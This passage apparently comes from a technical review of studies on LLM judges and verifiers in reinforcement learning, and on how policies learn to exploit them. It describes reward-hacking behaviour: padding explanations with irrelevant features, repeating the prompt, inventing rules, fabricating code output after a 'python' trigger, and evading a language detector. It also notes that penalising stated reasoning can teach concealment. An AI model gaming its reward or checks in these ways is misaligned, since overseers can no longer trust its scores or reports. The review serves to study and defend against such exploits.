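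Policies exploited both kinds of judge, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. Policies trained against the score-only judges learned tricks that didn't work on the reference judge, so its scores revealed the problem. The tricks that worked on the imitating judges also worked on the reference judge. They could be detected only by reading the responses, which makes this kind of failure more dangerous in this respect.

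Imitation may be part of the reason. A judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to fool one also learns to fool the other. Consistent with this, policies trained against judges that learned to reason without imitation did not fool the reference judge. But imitation can't be the full explanation, because the tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training.

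### Why the evaluation needs a different judge

A policy can raise its training judge's score by writing better responses or by producing responses that the judge overrates. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but scoring the same responses with another judge can, if that judge makes different mistakes.

Suppose that a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus an error, and that the two are independent and vary equally. If training selects for high scores until the average has risen by 2 points, about 1 point comes from better quality and 1 from error. A second judge will then report a rise of

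1 + ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, the second judge reports a rise of 1, which is the true improvement. If ρ is 0.8, it reports 1.8 and seems to confirm nearly all of the gain. Real reward hacking can be much worse than this, because a policy may find responses on which the error is huge.

A larger or better-known model is therefore not automatically a suitable evaluator. Its suitability depends on how differently it errs, which is hard to know in advance except in artificial tasks where a program can compute the true quality. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on any single judge or benchmark, and suggest using several judges and training those judges on known tricks. It also takes little effort to have people read a sample of the highest-scoring responses, which is how these researchers found the invented policies.

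### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tried to build a better judge by rewarding its reasons as well as its verdict. Their judges compare two responses and choose the better one. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, within a limit of 100, which the human annotator took to mean characters. The annotator preferred response B and listed four points. Three were faults in response A, such as never naming the product and exceeding the limit, and the fourth was that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B but made none of these points. It praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting any characters. The larger model o3 also chose B and gave three of the four points.

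Wang and colleagues treat each such point as a reason, and they define a judge's rationale consistency as the average share of human reasons that the judge also gives. A language model matches the judge's reasons to the human ones, and each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't count several times. The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. This measure is somewhat harsh, because a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotator left out.

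In training, the judge's reward is zero if it chooses the wrong response. If it chooses correctly, the reward depends on its ordered list of reasons:

R = Σ P(k) / number of human reasons

The sum covers the positions k at which the judge's reason matches a human one, and P(k) is the share of matches among its first k reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons. If only the judge's first and third reasons match, it scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If only its third and fourth match, it scores (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21. This encourages the judge to put its best reasons first. But extra reasons at the end of the list can't lower the score and might match by luck, so the judge still has some incentive to pad the list.

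The table compares judges trained on the verdict alone with judges trained on both, using two benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better response.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

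Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both the verdict and the reasons raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training, and dropped below 0.1% with the combined reward. The model that measured these changes was not the one that gave the training rewards, so they are more convincing than the rise to 0.96 in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. On creative writing, labelled by other annotators, consistency improved only from 0.24 to 0.25.

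Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each 30B judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. Since a policy that refused to write anything had scored 89.6% there, the seven-point gain is weak evidence of better writing. The method also needs people to write out their reasons, which limits how much training data it can use.

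### Scores that match the chance of being right

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) instead wanted a judge whose scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct.

Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model made by their company FuturixAI, writes no reasoning. It answers the question "Is the final answer correct?" with a probability. They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because such models tend to favour one position. They then adjust the probability p with the formula

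r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Labelled answers from other models gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. A raw probability of 0.80, for example, becomes a reward of 0.71.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the judge on mathematics, where they could evaluate the policy with known answers instead of another judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 updates with different rewards:

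| Reward | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary probabilities from the same base model, adjusted in the same way | 75.5 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8 |
| Answer check | 76.9 |

FuturixAI's judge did as well as the answer check without seeing any answers during training. Its lead over the base model's ordinary probabilities could be due to chance. This comparison tests only FuturixAI's extra training, which taught its model to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. It doesn't test calibration, because Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged and adjusted both sets of probabilities in the same way. The extra training did make the scores more accurate. On the policy's own solutions, the average gap between score and true accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary probabilities. The average reward from FuturixAI's judge stayed slightly below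 the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the run lasted only 100 updates, and the policies that invented rules did so only after at least 700.

The judge's calibration was also worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were right. The policy trained this way scored 74.1 on MATH-500, compared with 75.3 when trained with the answer check. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment were right.

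These failures point to a general limit of calibration, which describes a judge's average accuracy on a certain mix of responses. Training changes that mix. A judge can be perfectly calibrated on ordinary responses and still give a score of 0.9 to a strange one absent from the calibration set.

The experiment also used one training run per reward, a judge about fifteen times larger than the policy, and only problems with known answers. An essay has no correct answer, so the closest equivalent would be the chance that readers prefer it to another essay. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was weaker at predicting such preferences. On two benchmarks of better and worse responses, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs gave more accurate probabilities than the judge did.

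## Measuring exploitation when the true quality of the reasoning is known

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a program computes exactly how good each explanation is, so they didn't need a second judge. They trained a small model against deliberately flawed judges and compared each judge's scores with the true ones throughout training.

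### Scoring an explanation exactly

The policy explains why an access rule allowed or blocked an AI agent's request to use a tool, for example to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and login status, and any earlier violations. Each feature has only a few possible values, so the program can list the decision for all 124,416 possible requests.

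From that list, the program can find which features decide a particular case. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose the only rule blocks users without a login from sending personal data to a public website. When this rule blocks a request, the minimal reason consists of the missing login, the personal data and the public destination, and the user's role is irrelevant.

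A second program picks out the features that an explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever minimal reason it covers best. The true score is

score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

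The score measures whether an explanation is right about the rules, not whether it reflects how the model produced its text. The score also applies to the whole explanation, so the study tests flawed judgments of reasons but not credit assignment between steps.

### Why padding earned full marks

One of the flawed judges checks only whether the cited features are sufficient. Late in training against it, the policy explained a blocked request by citing eight features. The user was an intern with read access and no login, was sending an email with personal data and credentials to a public website, and had two earlier violations. Only three of the eight features mattered. The precision is 3/8 = 0.375 and the recall is 1, so the true score is 0.55, but the judge gave the explanation a score of 1.

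The table shows how this judge treats other explanations of such a case, assuming the three features are the only minimal reason.

| Features cited | True score | Sufficiency judge |
|---|---|---|
| The three that decide | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | Below 1 |
| The three and five others | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The policy gets less reward if it leaves out a relevant feature, but adding irrelevant features to a complete explanation doesn't reduce the reward. The policy can therefore always get the full reward by citing all ten features, even when it can't identify the relevant ones.

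### Auditing a judge before training

Arunkumar and colleagues audited each judge before or, in some cases, after using it, on explanations whose citations they had chosen. For each of 60 decisions, they wrote explanations that cited a whole minimal reason, half of one, every feature, or only irrelevant features. Other explanations gave the decision without reasons or stated the wrong decision.

The audit measures selection error, which is how often the judge scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counted as half a mistake. In the table above, the sufficiency judge makes a full mistake when it scores all ten features (true score 0.46) above two of the three right ones (true score 0.80), and half a mistake when it scores all ten the same as the right three. The audit also measures whether the judge is optimistic, meaning its scores are above the true scores on average, or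 pessimistic, meaning they are below.

Selection error is a suitable measure for GRPO because advantages depend on comparisons within a group. A judge that scores every explanation 0.2 too high still produces correct advantages.

The next table gives the audit results for rules of the same kind as those used in training, and the true scores the policies reached. Where there are two figures, the researchers ran the training twice.

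| Judge | Selection error | Average score minus truth | Final true score | Updates without signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only (right decision) | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
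| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language model picks out the features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

### What the policies learned

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which had first been trained to imitate another model's explanations. It started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 decisions under rules it never trained on. Training on the exact score raised this to an average of 0.871 over two runs, so the policy could learn better explanations when it was rewarded for them.

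Outcome-only training ended at 0.714, which is within the margin of error of the starting score. The policy's stated decision was nearly always right, so all eight explanations in a group usually got the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 updates had no reward differences to train on.

With the sufficiency judge, the true score fell to 0.667, while the judge's score on the same test decisions was 0.940. During training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations used slightly fewer words, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding. The recall-only judge, which also ignores irrelevant citations, led to the same behavior.

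The language-model judge did no measurable harm in a single run, with a final score of 0.865. But this judge, a Claude Haiku model, only identified which features the explanation cited. The program still calculated precision and recall from that list, so the policy could not raise its score by sounding convincing, as policies have done with judges that choose the score themselves. Penalising a model's stated reasoning can teach it to conceal that reasoning instead of changing it.

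The judge was pessimistic on the audit's explanations, but at the start of training in this run it gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true score was 0.731. Whether a judge is optimistic can therefore depend on the source of the explanations it scores.

### How much damage to expect

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final score under the exact reward (0.871) minus the final true score under the flawed judge. They fitted a formula to the 13 runs with flawed judges:

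damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of updates in which the group's rewards differed. The factor β is 1.81 for optimistic judges and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204.

The researchers include u because a wrong ranking can harm the policy only if it enters an update. They explain that the factor is larger for optimistic judges because an optimistic judge can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one marks down good work and wastes some of the signal.

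The formula underestimates damage at the low end. If no update carries a signal, it predicts no damage, but the policy would stay at its starting score of 0.731, 0.140 below the result of exact training. This probably explains why the formula predicts damage of only 0.071 for outcome-only training, when the actual figure was 0.158. Damage is measured against exact training, so it includes improvement that never happened. Even in the first sufficiency run, only 0.064 of the 0.204 damage was a fall below the starting score.

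The difference between optimistic and pessimistic judges also depends on u in these runs. The sufficiency judge and the judge that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192) and did similar damage (0.204 and 0.232 for the sufficiency judge, 0.193 and 0.223 for the other). The sufficiency judge looks worse only because it did that damage in about 60% as many useful updates. When the damage is fitted using selection error alone, the slope is about 0.60 for optimistic judges and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses their order.

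### What held up in the second set of runs

The researchers rewrote the training program for different hardware and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic judges was clearer than before. With matching setups, the sufficiency judge caused losses of 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while misreading 15% of features caused losses of only 0.018 and 0.012. The recall-only judge caused the largest loss, 0.122. The judge with a missing rule and the judge that confused similar features again did little or no harm.

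The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency judge did some damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage was more than two standard errors above zero. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The formula had predicted 0.311 for the first new run, and the result was 0.084. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several technical explanations, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for the gap. The audit is therefore better for ranking judges than for predicting how much harm one will do.

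The policy's starting ability also mattered. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 after its standard preparation, but 0.087 after longer preparation had made it better at the task. A weak policy may fail to learn the exploit within 150 updates.

The team also tested the trained Qwen models on five real access policies from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965. Its average score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, although its precision was nearly the lowest. Most of the access policies involve few features, so citing them all lowers precision only slightly. An exact score can still reward padding if its formula gives too little weight to precision.

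No policy in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, because training an 8-billion-parameter model needed more memory than the researchers had. Training on real policies also did not give a second measurement, because the untrained model already scored 0.759 and most updates carried no signal. All the evidence on damage therefore comes from one family of artificial rules.

### Two answers to how accurate a reward must be

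In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much reward error a policy can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs while corrupting the test results that supplied the reward. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of rollouts.

With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average late-training score was within one point of the 0.890 reached with clean rewards, although the margins of error allow a loss of up to about four points. With 30% reversed, the loss was about two points. At 40%, the best score was eight points lower than with clean rewards, and at 50% it was thirty points lower.

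GRPO can tolerate this kind of noise for a simple reason. Reversing a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If A is the correct advantage and each group has a probability p of being reversed, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 0.2, this is 0.6 · A, so the policy still learns in the right direction but from a weaker signal. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit.

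Errors in the rewards of individual rollouts did more harm than errors that reversed whole groups, because they change how rollouts rank within a group. The best score was 0.864 with 10% of rollouts reversed, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed, and 0.900 with clean rewards. A real judge could be much worse than either kind of error. When a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run.

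*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* supports the same view, since using an inexpensive grader lowered its policies' scores by only one to three points on average. But some individual results were worse. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed equally well with the reference judges, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the policy trained with Gemma improved from 0.16 to 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen3-8B fell to 0.08.

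That policy had started as a copy of its grader, Qwen3-8B, but this can't be the whole explanation for the failure, because training with Qwen3-8B as the grader also lowered the scores of policies with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. With another weak grader, LFM2 24B, the smallest policy's responses shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, and they leave the cause of these failures open.

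Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Rewarding the word "python" destroyed a policy's accuracy. When the checker instead accepted half of all wrong answers at random, accuracy was still 82.2%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

### Random and systematic errors

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different kinds of error. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if that probability depends on something else about the problem or the response. Whole-group reversals and random false acceptances are random errors, and the "python" rule is systematic.

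For random errors, Gupta and Joshi describe the remaining signal with one number:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.6. In theory, a policy should keep learning as long as J is positive.

A systematic error in the checker can change J during training. When hardly any wrong solutions contain the trigger, J is close to 1 and the checker looks excellent. As the policy learns to produce the trigger, more wrong solutions pass and J falls towards zero.

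Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends on how common the trigger is at first and on what tends to accompany it. They measured the second factor by averaging the true advantages of all responses that contain the trigger. They then trained models with different three-word phrases as triggers:

| Phrase that earned full reward | Share of responses before training | Average true advantage | Final true reward |
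|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Clean training reached about 0.9. The first two phrases usually appear in correct working, so the policy learned to use them while still doing the sums. Nearly every response then earned full reward, so training stalled. The third and fourth phrases were associated with wrong answers. The third was rare enough to disappear before training reinforced it. The fourth comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

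The "python" trigger involved a change in the policy's behavior as well as its wording. The policy began to write code that it could not run, and then made up the output. This explains why such a small error in the checker could ruin the arithmetic.

An exploit also has to earn more reward than solving the problem. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A policy that can solve most of the sums earns more by solving them. This suggests that a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts is safer than one that is reliably wrong about a certain phrase, even if their error rates are equal.

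Wrong rejections were less harmful, even when they were systematic. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repeated words that made the language detector fail. Both then learned to do the sums, though later than usual.

How much random noise a policy can tolerate also depends on the model and on how stable the training is. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with random errors on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. In Arunkumar and colleagues' study, an earlier version of the training program did not limit the size of an update. With that version, misreading 15% of features lowered the true score to 0.083, and even one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

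A judge's random mistakes can also lower some scores more than others because of how the scoring formula works. Suppose three of ten features matter and an explanation cites exactly those three. If the judge misreads each feature 15% of the time, it will on average miss about 0.45 of the relevant ones and add about one irrelevant one, which lowers the score from 1 to roughly 0.77. An explanation that cites all ten drops only from 0.46 to about 0.44, so the random misreadings narrow the gap between the two explanations.

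### What an audit can miss

Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's error rate before training can't predict the result. Arunkumar and colleagues offer selection error as a solution, but it only works if the audit includes the kinds of examples the judge gets wrong. Their audit contained padded explanations, so it could detect a judge that ignores padding. An audit of the arithmetic checker on ordinary solutions would find almost no errors unless it included the word "python". Replies that give no reasons belong in the audit of any step judge, since classifier judges have given such replies high scores.

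Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a training run's record of responses and rewards can't by itself show whether any accepted answer is wrong. The same checker would produce the same record whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. The proof assumes no other knowledge about correctness. A person who reads the responses brings in such knowledge, which is why reading samples has exposed so many exploits.

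Checking some responses during training is another option, but its effect depends on which responses are checked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a more reliable but resource-intensive check on a limited number of solutions that had passed a less intensive one. In two coding tasks, targeted checks nearly eliminated the exploits. Random checks with the same budget and penalty did not, despite using more labels. In 33 of 39 runs, a measurement taken at the start correctly predicted whether the checks would suppress the exploits.

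The reliable check also has to run often enough. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one on every tenth update, it mostly prevented stalling but only slowed the "python" collapse. Using the perfect checker on every second update prevented the collapse, although the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

A developer can also search for exploits automatically. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find responses that a frozen reward model scores too highly, and a second to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. When the policy is trained, the second model reduces the reward for suspicious responses. This could find exploits that nobody thought to include in an audit, but the policy may still find one that the search missed.
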